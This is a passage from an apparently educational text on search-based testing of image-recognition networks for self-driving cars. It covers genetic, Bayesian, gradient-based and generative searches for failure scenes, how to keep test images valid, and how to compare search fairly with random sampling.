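V is the old velocity, P the current position, w, c₁ and c₂ are fixed weights, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a scene has its sun at 15°, a velocity of −3°, a previous best position of 10° and a swarm best of 2°. With w = 0.7, c₁ = c₂ = 1.5 and both random numbers at 0.5, the new velocity is −2.1 − 3.75 − 9.75 = −15.6, which puts the sun at 0.6° below the horizon. This update works for sun height but not for clothing, because there is no sensible way to move 40% of the way from a red coat to a patterned one.

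Moghadam and colleagues used these algorithms to generate roads on which a lane-keeping system in a simulator would leave its lane. The fitness was the car's distance from the lane centre. They compared their algorithms with five tools from a 2021 competition, following the competition's procedure. Under the looser driving limits, the "plus" strategy found considerably more failures than the other tools. Each of their new algorithms found at least one failure in every experiment, which they regard as a distinctive advantage. The study varied road shapes, so it is evidence about the search algorithms more than about errors in single images.

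### One objective for each kind of error

*Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search* (2020) tests networks that locate points on a face, for example to detect drowsy drivers. A single fitness value, such as the average error over all points, can hide a large error at the corner of one eye. The study therefore treats the error at each point as a separate objective and searches for a set of images that together cause a severe error at every point.

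Ordinary multi-objective search compares scenes by dominance. One scene dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. With many objectives, almost no scene dominates another, so selection becomes random. If the objective values of two scenes were independent random numbers, one would dominate the other in half of comparisons with two objectives, but in only one in 67 million with 27. *Scalable and Practical Automated Testing of Deep Learning Models and Systems* (Ul Haq, 2022), a dissertation that includes the face study, used 27 facial points.

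Algorithms designed to generate test suites avoid this problem by keeping the best scene for each objective separately. Once a scene causes the error for one objective, the search can use its remaining images for the others. Ul Haq also points out that some errors may be impossible to provoke, so a search with a limited budget has to shift effort away from them while it runs.

For the pedestrian detector, the program could search for scenes in which the detector misses a child, misses a wheelchair user, classifies the man with the bicycle as a cyclist, or detects the runner on the poster. One scene does not need to cause all four errors. If the detector reliably detects wheelchair users, the program might drop that objective after 500 images without progress and use the rest of its budget on the poster.

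Ul Haq reports that his methods did better than the alternatives by a statistically significant margin. The face study also compared several algorithms, and it learned rules for which head postures lead to severe errors at a given point. The result supports splitting up the objectives, but the images came from a simulator for faces inside a car, so it does not show how many pedestrian errors the method would find.

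### When every image is expensive

With path tracing at a minute per image, a genetic search with 1,200 images takes 20 hours. Bayesian optimisation puts more computation into choosing each image. It fits a cheap substitute model, the surrogate, to the results so far, and uses it to predict the detector's score for scenes that nobody has rendered:

1. The program renders a few dozen scenes spread over the allowed set.
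2. It fits the surrogate to their scores.
3. It computes a predicted score and an uncertainty for thousands of new scenes, which takes seconds.
4. It renders the scene with the lowest value of predicted score minus a multiple of the uncertainty.
5. It adds the result to the data and returns to step 2.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar scenes get similar scores. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, give the formulas for a new scene u:

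predicted score = k(u) · (K + σ²I)⁻¹ · y

variance = k(u,u) − k(u) · (K + σ²I)⁻¹ · k(u)ᵀ

Here y is the list of scores so far, with their average subtracted. K is a table of the similarities between each pair of rendered scenes, k(u) lists the similarity of u to each of those scenes, σ² is the noise in the scores, and I is the identity matrix. The uncertainty in step 4 is the square root of the variance.

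If scores average 0.8 with a typical spread of 0.2, and the only scene rendered so far scored 0.6 with no noise, a new scene with a similarity of 0.9 to it gets a predicted score of 0.8 − 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.62 and an uncertainty of 0.2 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.09. A scene with a similarity of 0.3 gets a predicted score of 0.74 and an uncertainty of 0.19.

The multiple in step 4 determines which scene the program tries next. With a multiple of 1, the near scene has the lower value (0.53 against 0.55), so the program stays near the low score it already has. With a multiple of 2, the distant scene has the lower value (0.36 against 0.45), so the program tries that one. A developer would choose a small multiple to understand one weakness and a larger one if they suspect several.

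The method suits searches over perhaps a dozen numerical parameters, using a few hundred images that each take a lot of computation. It becomes slow with many thousands of images, because the size of the matrix K grows with the square of their number. Categorical parameters such as coat type need a similarity measure defined by hand. The method also works badly if the detector's score jumps between neighbouring scenes, because the surrogate's predictions are then mostly wrong.

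Dreossi and colleagues proposed this search, but their reported results come from evenly spaced sampling with a Halton sequence. They placed a picture of a Honda Civic on a country road, varied its position and the look of the image, and ran two detectors on 1,000 images. SqueezeDet, a detector for driving, generally had high scores but had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road on the right. YOLO, a general-purpose detector, had a blind area on the far left, and its confidence fell with distance. The experiment used only one car model and one background. It shows that plotting scores over the scene parameters can reveal a weak region, but not that Bayesian optimisation finds such a region sooner.

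Surrogates also work with other algorithms. A genetic search can create 100 new scenes, rank them with the surrogate, and render only the ten with the lowest predictions. Ul Haq's method SAMOTA combines surrogates with many-objective search to test complete driving systems, where each test is a whole simulated drive. In *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, Zohdinasab (2024) reports that a surrogate was indispensable for finding driving failures with features the tester had specified in advance.

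### Follow the gradient through the renderer

The methods so far treat the renderer and detector as a closed box. If the program can compute how the score changes with each scene parameter, it can use this gradient to choose which way to change the scene. Because the detector is a neural network, the program can compute how the score changes with each pixel. A differentiable renderer gives how each pixel changes with each scene parameter. By the chain rule, multiplying the two and summing over all pixels gives the gradient.

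Suppose lowering the sun by one degree darkens 200 coat pixels by 3 grey levels each, and the score falls by 0.0001 for each grey level a pixel loses. The score should then fall by 200 × 3 × 0.0001 = 0.06 per degree. The program lowers the sun a little, renders the scene again and recomputes the gradient.

With an ordinary renderer, the program can estimate the same slope from finite differences by rendering the scene with the sun slightly higher and slightly lower. This takes two images per parameter at each step, or 16 for eight numerical parameters. A surface with 10,000 corner points has 30,000 coordinates and would need 60,000 images per step, whereas a differentiable renderer still needs only one forward and one backward calculation. A differentiable renderer is therefore worth using mainly when there are very many parameters.

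In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) compared the approaches. They rendered 3D models of 30 objects from traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, on a plain background and varied only position and rotation. They tested Inception-v3, then a well-known image classifier. It recognised 83% of the renders in ordinary views, slightly more than its accuracy on real photographs, so the rendering alone did not reduce its accuracy.

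Inception-v3 classified objects in random poses correctly only about 3% of the time. Many of these poses, such as a bus floating upside down, are irrelevant for driving. However, rotating an object by only about 8° to 10° from a correctly classified pose could cause an error. Two other classifiers also misclassified more than 99% of the images that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, and the detector YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses. These networks date from 2012 to 2018, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current detector would perform.

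To compare search methods, Alcorn and colleagues chose a wrong class, such as "fireboat" for a fire truck, and counted how often each method reached it:

| Method | Wrong class reached | Median score for the wrong class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

The differentiable renderer did worst because its approximate gradients were very noisy. It also produced poorer images, so Alcorn and colleagues do not regard its result as directly comparable. Finite differences beat random search, but the lead is hard to interpret because the two methods may have used different numbers of images. Every method had 100 iterations, but a random iteration tries one new pose, whereas a finite-difference step over the study's nine parameters takes 18 images. If random search rendered only one image per iteration,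 it used about an eighteenth of the images and still reached 78%.

In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) built a faster and more exact differentiable renderer. They described the light around an object with 147 numbers and changed these, or the object's shape, until a classifier gave the wrong answer. The search usually took a few seconds and fewer than ten steps. Changes found this way misled the classifier more often than random changes of equal strength. Light that misled one network also misled four others 43.5% to 81.2% of the time.

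Restricting the light to a realistic sky with only three parameters made failures harder to find but did not eliminate them. This is probably the more relevant result for a car outdoors, because an optimiser with 147 free parameters can produce studio lighting that never occurs on a street.

Their retraining experiment is a fairer test of search than most, because it compares searched images with random ones and measures the result on real photographs. They trained a classifier on a standard set of small images plus 100 rendered images, with lighting chosen either at random or by the search. They then tested it on 500 photographs of oranges lit by projected patterns. Averaged over five trained networks, the classifier recognised 4.6% of the oranges without the rendered images, 40.4% with randomly lit ones, and 65.8% with ones lit by the search. Most of the gain came from adding varied light,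 but the search added about 25 percentage points. The photographs show a single kind of object in a laboratory, so the size of the gain may not carry over to streets.

Alcorn and colleagues found that this kind of repair carried over poorly to new objects. They retrained AlexNet, an older classifier, on failing poses of their 30 objects, and its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven objects held out of training, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. In the pedestrian example, adding images of one child model to the training data may likewise fix the detector for that model but for few other pedestrians.

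A differentiable renderer has trouble with the event that matters most in the example, when the van's edge moves and uncovers the child. Beilharz and Wallis (2025), in *MRD*, explain that a pixel can change smoothly, as its surface becomes brighter or darker, or suddenly, when an edge moves across it and it shows a different object. If the van moves back by a centimetre, its side looks the same, and almost all of the change happens at the edge, where pixels switch from van to child. A renderer that ignores edges therefore computes a gradient near zero for the van's position, although that position decides whether the detector finds the child. The renderer of Liu and colleagues leaves out changes in visibility. Newer ones, such as the one Beilharz and Wallis used, account for them by sampling extra light paths near edges and shadow boundaries, which takes more computation.

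Beilharz and Wallis used the gradient to search for scenes that differ physically but produce almost the same activity inside a vision network. As a proof of principle, they did this for the shapes and materials of single objects with six networks. The same method could show, for example, whether a detector's response depends on the shape of a coat or only on its surface. Finite differences or a genetic search is simpler for finding misses with eight scene parameters, half of which are categories.

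### Fill a map with different failures

The genetic search above ended with four nearly identical children. To avoid this, the program can reward variety. In illumination search, it fills a map in which every cell stands for a combination of features and holds the worst scene found for it:

1. The tester chooses two or three features, such as sun height and visible share, and divides them into ranges.
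2. The program renders some random scenes and puts each into its cell.
3. It picks a filled cell, mutates the scene in it and renders the result.
4. It determines the cell of the new scene. If the cell is empty or its current scene has a higher margin, the new scene takes its place.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

A scene competes only with others in the same cell, so a very bad dusk scene cannot push out a slightly bad noon scene. For the pedestrian detector, the map might look like this after 5,000 images (illustrative lowest margins):

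| Sun height | 100% visible | 80% visible | 65% visible | 50% visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45° | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 15° | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 2° | 0.29 | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| −6° | 0.22 | 0.08 | −0.07 | −0.18 |

The detector fails only where low light and partial occlusion are combined. The margin of 0.04 at 15° and 50% suggests that more searching there could also produce a miss. A high margin, such as the 0.41 at the top left, is less informative because it means only that the search found no worse scene, and a different coat or background might still produce one.

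Zohdinasab developed several tools of this kind. DeepHyperion-CS fills such maps and favours scenes that have already led to new cells. In tests on handwritten digits and a simulated self-driving car, it found failures with more varied features than competing tools did. DeepAtash targets one cell, which helps when the car meets conditions on the road that were rare in development. Both tools need experts to define the features, whereas DeepTheia extracts them automatically with a generative model. Participants in a study judged the resulting groups of images to be fairly coherent. But when Zohdinasab asked software engineers to assess explanations of failures, including such maps, the engineers found none of the explanations useful in 28% of the cases.

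The program can also keep an archive of scenes instead of a map, and reward new scenes for being different. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) did this with DESIGNATE, a method described in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*. They tested a network trained on Cityscapes images to assign a class to every pixel. The search varied the test car's position and direction, a simulator produced an image of the street with each pixel labelled by class, and a translation network turned that into a realistic image.

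The search minimised two values, the overlap between true and predicted car pixels and the similarity to the closest image in the archive. Attaoui and colleagues compared images using the internal features of a second network, because a slight turn of the car changes almost every pixel even though the street is the same. The algorithm, NSGA-II, first sorts scenes by dominance, then ranks equally dominant scenes higher if their values lie far from those of the others. A new image enters the archive if it differs enough from every image there, and it replaces a similar image if the network did worse on the new one.

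Each run used 12 scenes per generation for 100 generations. The random baseline used 1,200 images from the same simulator and translator. The table gives the number of images kept, averaged over ten runs, and statistics for the overlap of car pixels, where a lower overlap means the network did worse.

| Method | Images kept | Mean overlap | Median overlap | Median difference between images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
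| Random scenes, translated | 1,185 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 10.99 |
| Search for low overlap only, translated | 893 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 12.83 |
| DESIGNATE, both goals, translated | 721 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 14.97 |
| DESIGNATE without translation | 1,190 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 12.90 |

Searching only for low overlap found images on which the network did slightly worse, but DESIGNATE found more varied ones. In at least a quarter of DESIGNATE's images, the network classified no car pixels correctly. Retraining on DESIGNATE's images raised the network's accuracy by eight percentage points, more than retraining on images from the competing methods. Results were similar in a second test on images of the surface of Mars, where the median overlap was 0.49 for DESIGNATE and 0.64 for random scenes.

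The comparison somewhat favors the search, because DESIGNATE's archive drops the easier of two similar images, while the random images all count. Passing the random images through the same archive would have separated the effect of the search from that of the selection. DESIGNATE's advantage is real but modest. If one image is drawn from each method, the network does worse on DESIGNATE's image about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

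Attaoui and colleagues also had to deal with cars that the translator left out, so they discarded every image on which the network did much worse than on the simulator's version of the same scene. This removes images with missing cars, but it also removes real failures that appear only in the realistic image, the failures a developer would most like to see.

### Search inside a generative model

A search can also vary numbers produced by an autoencoder instead of scene parameters such as sun height and distance. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and rebuilds the image from it. After training, small changes to the code produce plausible variations of the image, such as a thicker line or a different tilt. Because the autoencoder is a network, the program can compute the gradient without a differentiable renderer.

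In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025) trained a conditional autoencoder, which takes the desired class as an extra input, on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. They used gradients to search the latent codes for images that the tested classifier got wrong, and grouped these images by their codes. The search found up to 75 times as many misclassified images as random sampling of codes, with failures for every class in both datasets. It also detected faults that they had deliberately added to a network.

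The factor of 75 is the best case, and the images are small pictures of single objects. In a street scene, the correct answer includes where each person is, and a latent code gives the tester no direct control over that. The numbers in the code also don't correspond to named features. One step may darken the sky, change a coat and move a van together, so the developer learns that the detector fails on an image but not which change caused the failure.

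These searches can also drift to images that no longer match their labels. Attaoui and colleagues ran TACTIC, a tool that searches over the weather code of an image-translation network. The median overlap was 80% to 90% for sun, night and snow at night. It was 10% for rain and snow by day, but those images contained no recognisable cars. Judged by overlap alone, they would have looked like the tool's greatest successes.

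A language model can also choose the scenes, as in DriveDreamer-RSI, but the gain reported there comes from training and does not show how many failures the method finds per image. A language model may be a good source of starting scenes for a genetic search because it can propose costumes or objects that are missing from the parameter list.

### A fair comparison with random sampling

Random sampling is the baseline, and sometimes it is enough. In the experiment with random poses, the classifier was wrong almost every time, so finding errors didn't require an optimiser. A search is worthwhile when the detector is already good. If failures make up only 0.01% of the allowed scenes, a 95% chance of finding one requires about 30,000 random images. That takes about eight hours at one second per image, or three weeks at one minute per image.

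Both methods should have the same budget, measured in rendered images or, better, in computing time. The budget must include the starting population, the images used for finite differences and for fitting a surrogate, and any tuning of the search. If a tester tries five mutation rates and reports the best, all five runs count toward the search's budget.

Every method here involves chance, so one run proves little. Suppose a search finds a miss in 6 out of 10 runs and random sampling in 3 out of 10. If the two methods were equally good, the search would still lead by at least that much about 18% of the time. Ten runs per method can therefore confirm only large differences. Attaoui and colleagues ran each method ten times but pooled all images for their statistical tests. Images from the same run are not independent because they descend from each other, so the paper's extremely small p-values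 overstate the certainty of its results.

Counting failures is also misleading when they repeat. A search that finds 40 misses of the same child at dusk has found one weakness, while random sampling that finds five misses in different streets may have found five. It is better to count the map cells that contain at least one failure, using the same map for both methods. The tester should fix the map before the runs, because a map drawn afterwards will tend to favour whatever the search found.

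Rendering noise can produce false failures. Suppose noise from path tracing and the simulated camera gives the score a standard deviation of 0.02, and a search renders 100 scenes whose true score is 0.55. Each scene has about a 0.6% chance of scoring below the failure limit of 0.5, so the chance of at least one false failure is about 46%. A search makes this problem worse than random sampling does because it keeps returning to scenes just above the limit and then picks the lowest score. Noise also makes finite differences less reliable. If raising the sun by a tenth of a degree changes the score by 0.001, noise of 0.02 hides the slope, and the program has to use a larger step.

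Using the same random numbers for every image makes the comparison between scenes steadier, but the search may then find a scene that fails only with that one pattern of noise. Each failure therefore needs to be checked on new images with different noise. If scene I from the genetic search fails in 10 out of 10 repeats, it is a solid finding. If it fails in 3 out of 10, the developer should still keep it, provided the noise resembles that of the real camera, because the detector would miss the child in about a third of the images and the car may need several of those images to decide to brake.

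## Keep the images physically feasible and valid

A search returns the images with the lowest margins, and some of them show things that no camera will ever record. Before treating an image as evidence of a weakness in the pedestrian detector, the developer should check whether the scene could occur physically, whether it lies in the operational design domain, whether the label is still right, and how likely the scene is. Each image below fails only one of these checks.

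| Image | Can occur | In the domain | Label right | Likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The child's shadow points towards the low sun | no | yes | yes | – |
| A child crosses in a snowstorm, but the domain excludes snow | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The label lists a child at 20 metres, but the generator drew a litter bin | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A person in a T-rex costume crosses at dusk | yes | yes | yes | no |

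An impossible scene has a probability of zero, so likelihood only matters for scenes that can occur. The image of a person in a T-rex costume is a valid test image because it is feasible, inside the domain and correctly labelled. If the detector misses the person, that is a real failure, but it adds little to an estimate of how often the car will miss someone because the scene is rare.

Papers often use "valid" in a weaker sense. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) calls an image valid if a person can confidently assign it to one of the classes. It notes that a digitally altered photo of a dog may look very unrealistic and still be recognisable. By this definition, the image of the child with the wrong shadow is also valid.

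### Pixel changes and scene changes

The best-known way to make a network fail is to change the pixels of an image directly, without involving a scene. In a classic adversarial example, an algorithm changes the pixels by small amounts until the network gives a wrong answer, while a person sees no difference. A typical limit is 2 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel value. The algorithm uses the network's gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each value.

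Small changes to many pixel values add up. As an illustration, suppose there are 30,000 values around the child (100 by 100 pixels in three colours), and each shifts the score by 0.00001 per level. Moving all of them by 2 levels in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 30,000 × 2 × 0.00001 = 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3, and the detector misses her. Random noise of the same size typically changes the score by only √30,000 × 2 × 0.00001, or about 0.003, because most of the effects cancel out.

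Coats, lamps and clouds do not produce 30,000 pixel changes that all go in the harmful direction. Pixels in a real scene change together. If the sun sinks by a degree, the whole coat gets darker and every shadow gets longer. Real changes are also often large. When the van moves by half a metre, thousands of pixels switch from white paint to grey coat, a larger change than the 2-level limit allows. The limit therefore excludes most images of slightly different scenes, while allowing many images that match no scene. Lens blur, noise and compression would probably also disturb such a fine pattern before it reached the network. Riccio and Tonella consider these inputs more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, since similar corruption is rare in the field unless the camera malfunctions.

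An adversarial example still shows that a very small change in some direction can turn a score of 0.9 into a miss, and that the score depends on fine patterns that people ignore. It also matters if an attacker could insert data between the camera and the network. A proof that no change within 2 levels can push the score below 0.5 would be more useful for road safety, because it would cover all sensor noise within 2 levels.

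### Building the limits into the search

Searching over scene parameters avoids arbitrary pixel patterns but can still produce impossible scenes. The simplest safeguard is to take each parameter's range from measurements. If the search can set a coat's reflectance to zero, it will probably produce a coat that reflects no light, and no such fabric exists. The tester can instead measure 200 coats and use the lowest and highest reflectances as limits. Another coat picked the same way would have a 2/201 chance, or about 1%, of falling outside that range. With only 20 coats, the chance would be almost 10%.

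Some parameters depend on each other. In Stuttgart, the sun never rises higher than about 65°, and its direction follows from the date and time. A program that picks a date and time and computes the sun's position from them can't produce an impossible sun. How much of the child is visible follows from the positions of the camera, the van and the child, so the program should choose the positions and compute the visible share. The remaining dependencies need hard constraints, like the wet-road rule in the combinatorial tests.

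The program can check each scene for collisions before rendering it. It tests whether the child's 3D model overlaps the van or the wall, and whether her feet touch the road. This usually takes milliseconds. If 30% of 1,200 new scenes fail the check and each image takes a minute to render, skipping them saves six hours of rendering. The program can also check lighting and weather, for example that shadows point away from the sun and that rain comes with clouds.

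Generated images have no 3D models to check, so a person or a model has to inspect the images themselves. *WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark for driving world models, uses a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, to look for flicker, sudden jumps in lighting and objects that pass through each other. Such judges can disagree. *LangDriveCTRL* (2025), which presents a system for editing driving scenes from written instructions, used three models to judge the results of three editing systems. For ChatSim, an older system, the collision rate was 23% to 28%, depending on the judge. For Cosmos it was 2.0% to 5.2%, a more than twofold difference between judges.

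If a scene breaks a rule, the program can discard it, repair it or penalise it. A penalty adds the size of the violation v, multiplied by a weight λ, to the margin m:

fitness = m + λ·v.

Suppose a feasible scene has a margin of 0.05. In another scene, the child is stuck 0.1 metres inside the van and the margin is −0.15. With λ = 1 per metre, the impossible scene has a fitness of −0.05, so the search prefers it to the feasible one. Raising λ to 5 increases that fitness to 0.35, and the search then prefers the feasible scene. The right weight is hard to know in advance.

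Attaoui and colleagues avoided having to choose a weight. Their search minimised a score between 0 and 1, and every irrelevant image got a fixed value of 2. An image was irrelevant if the test car was off the road, if no other car was visible, or if cars filled 40% or more of the picture. The last rule removed scenes in which the test car stood right in front of another car's door, where it is very easy to make the network fail. However, a fixed value does not guide the search back to feasible scenes. For the pedestrian detector, giving every infeasible scene a fitness of 1 + v would provide that guidance, also without a weight. The margin never exceeds 0.5, so every feasible scene would rank ahead of every infeasible one, and infeasible scenes would be ranked by how close they are to feasible.

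Repair works well for small errors. If crossover puts the child 10 centimetres inside the van, the program moves her to the nearest free spot and stores the new position so that later scenes don't inherit the old one. But this leaves the child touching the van in many repaired scenes.

Some limits are hard to write as rules, such as which clothes people wear in the rain. A generative model can learn them from recordings, and the search then stays within what the model produces, as in the latent-code search of Speth and colleagues. The program also has to keep the codes within bounds. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) limited each number in the code to the range observed during the generator's training, which preliminary experiments showed was essential for valid images. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation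 of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model to generate failures of a car at an intersection without using an external dataset, so agreement with recorded traffic would need a separate check. A model trained on recordings, however, inherits their gaps. If few wheelchair users appear in the data, the model may treat them as implausible.

### A loose constraint and a rendering defect

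Scene J from the genetic search shows a child in a black coat with the sun 3° below the horizon. The detector gives her a score of 0.53, a narrow pass. Suppose the developer now adds the brightness of the sun as a ninth parameter and lets it vary from 0 to 100% independently of the sun's height. Suppose also that the renderer has a defect. It treats the road as a thin sheet that blocks light from above but not from below. (All numbers here are illustrative.)

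| Sun height | Sun brightness | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3° | 0% | 0.53 | pass |
| −3° | 40% | 0.31 | fail |
| −5° | 90% | 0.12 | fail |

If the simulated sun keeps shining after it drops below the horizon, its light comes up through the road. The child's chin and the undersides of her sleeves are bright, and her shoulders are dark. Few if any people in the training images looked like this, so the detector's score drops. The search keeps the scenes with the lowest scores, and after a few generations nearly all of them are lit from below the ground. The labels are correct and every parameter is within its range, so the automatic checks don't flag these scenes. The developer may wrongly conclude that the detector handles dusk poorly.

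The defect would not have appeared if the brightness had been zero whenever the sun was below the horizon. A search can find combinations that trigger a defect, even one that affects a tiny part of the range, because a defect often lowers the score more than any real weakness does.

Two useful warning signs are failures that crowd into a corner of the allowed range and failures that disappear in a second renderer. If the developer path-traces the scene with a solid road, the score returns to about 0.53. After the developer ties brightness to sun height, the search finds the half-hidden child in the grey coat again, with a score of 0.44.

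### What people and automatic validators accept

Riccio and Tonella measured how often test generators produce unusable images. They compared five generators on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and ordinary photographs. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal numbers of a generative model, and DeepJanus changes a vector drawing of a digit. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images of the digit 5 for each of the two digit sets, and the four that could handle ordinary photographs produced 20 misclassified images of pizza.

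The 220 human assessors, recruited online, chose a class for each image or said that it showed none. Two assessors judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the two disagreed. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of images that people recognised as belonging to the task, and the second is the share of those that still showed the original class.

| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
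| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepXplore | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | not tested |

Sinvad's house-number images show most clearly that a generated image can lose its original label. The two assessors agreed on 74 images, of which 67 showed a recognisable digit but only about six still showed a 5. In the other 61 or so, the digit itself had changed, so the classifier may have been right. DLFuzz, which adds faint noise, did well on most of the measures in this table, although its images are adversarial examples that hardly any camera would record. A high score in the table is therefore not evidence that the images are physically feasible.

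The study also tested two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use an autoencoder trained on the classifier's training data and reject images that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. They accepted 84% of the images, and their results matched the human assessors' judgments 78% of the time.

Despite that average, the validators did poorly in some cases. For DeepXplore's handwritten digits, DAIV accepted all 18 images that people had rejected, and rejected 65 of the 75 that people had accepted. This was mainly because DeepXplore changes the background, which is always black in the training data. On photographs, both validators accepted everything, including the six images that people had rejected. They reached 87% agreement with people there only because people had accepted most of the images.

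Riccio and Tonella explain that such validators check whether an image resembles the training data, whereas people check what it means. For the pedestrian detector, such a validator might accept the child with the wrong shadow, because each patch of the image resembles the training data, and reject the T-rex costume. It is better to use the validator to decide which images people inspect first than to delete images. The study tested pictures of single objects, so the percentages will differ for street scenes.

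### Tests from diffusion models

Newer generators make better images, but those images can still lose their intended label. Maryam and colleagues ran the same genetic search with an autoencoder, a generative adversarial network and a diffusion model, and 364 people judged the results. The diffusion model did best on complex images. For photographs of pizza and teddy bears, people accepted 92% to 100% of its images as valid. Among the valid images, 86% to 93% of the pizza images still showed pizza, but only 49% to 56% of the teddy bear images still showed teddy bears.

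The search found failures faster with larger steps, and Maryam and colleagues saw no clear evidence that larger steps harmed validity across all models. But for the diffusion model on house numbers, the share of valid images fell from 39% to 23% with larger steps, and the share of those with the right label fell from 58% to 18%. Developers should therefore test the step size on their own images.

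Whether changing an image preserves its label depends on the task. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) used three diffusion methods to change the weather, season or place in simulator images while a network steered the car. It left out snow because a slippery road may require a different steering angle, which would make the old label wrong. The pedestrian detector doesn't have this problem, since adding snow doesn't change whether there is a child in the image.

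An automatic check compared the road in the altered image with the original. The researchers showed people 108 pairs of images, half of which had passed the check, and at least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs. The check had accepted 51 of these, 3 of them (6%) wrongly. The paper reports 3% because it divides by all 87. The check had also rejected 16 (a quarter) of the 64 pairs that people considered valid.

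The method with the least realistic images caused the most failures, so a comparison that counts only failures would rank it first. In conditions far from the training data, its images made DAVE-2, a steering network from Nvidia, leave the road 66 times, compared with 7 times for a method that repainted only selected parts of the image. The researchers think the lower realism and the larger distance from the training images both contributed.

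*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) ties validity to a written requirement, such as that the car must not accelerate "if a vehicle is within 10 meters, in front, and in the same lane". If the network meets the requirement on the original image, it must also meet it on the altered one, provided this precondition still holds. Testers may therefore change only features that the precondition does not mention, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead. If a rule concerns stopped school buses, turning the bus into a saloon car makes the test meaningless.

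A diffusion model made ten altered versions of each of 100 images per feature. Changing the vehicle ahead to blue, green or teal repeatedly made the network accelerate, and so did replacing it with a truck. Some edits broke the test's precondition. When the precondition was a green light and a clear lane, a classifier rejected some of the images in which only the background should have changed. For the pedestrian detector, the precondition is that a person stands in the braking zone and is at least half visible. An edit may change the colour of the person's coat, but adding a hedge in front of the person could hide too much of them, so the program has to check how much is visible after each edit.

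The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that diffusion models sometimes ignored a specified clothing colour. A test of grey coats may then contain red ones, in which case the label "person" is still correct but the conclusion about grey coats is wrong. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports that its generator produces realistic and coherent test images that reveal more informative failures than earlier tools, but testers still need to check each attribute.

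Vision-language models now do some of the checking. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) asked two of them whether a human driver would "plausibly encounter this exact scene", with a yes or no and a confidence from 1 to 5. This question mixes feasibility with likelihood. A model could answer no because a shadow is wrong, in which case the image should be discarded, or because hardly anyone wears a T-rex costume, in which case it should be kept. Asking about feasibility and likelihood separately would avoid this problem.

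*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) combines several measures of how much an altered image differs from its original, and uses active learning, in which a program selects the images for people to label next. This method was on average at least 12.9% more accurate than the baselines. The most direct way to prove that a scene is feasible is to build it. For *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), researchers recreated 53 rendered scenes in a real car, with a doll as the baby. The tested system's results for the real and rendered scenes agreed on 89% of the compared features.

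### How tight the limits should be

Tighter limits usually give more usable images and less variety. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured this with a single control. They moved each latent code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Setting ψ = 1 leaves the code unchanged, and smaller values give more typical images. For handwritten digits, people accepted 11 of 25 test images at ψ = 1 and 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6, while a measure of visual variety fell from 0.194 to 0.152. At ψ = 0.5, they accepted 17, and variety fell to 0.143. For small colour photographs, they accepted 13 at ψ = 1 and 16 at ψ = 0.5, while variety fell from 0.424 to 0.338. With 25 images per setting, a difference of three could easily be chance, but variety fell in all three datasets tested.

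For road safety, excluding a real event is worse than letting an impossible scene through. An impossible scene wastes rendering time and a minute of inspection and, at worst, leads to an unnecessary repair. If a constraint excludes a real event, testing cannot reveal that the detector fails on it. The pedestrian in the 2018 Uber crash was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. A rule that people cross only at crosswalks would describe most traffic correctly but would have excluded this scene.

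The search should therefore follow the same rule as the test plan, with hard constraints only against impossible or out-of-domain scenes. Likelihood should affect only the order in which people review the failures. The developer could also use perhaps a fifth of the budget for a search with much wider ranges and have a person review every failure it finds. Most images from this wider search will be wasted, but it is the part of the search that can find an event missing from the measurements.

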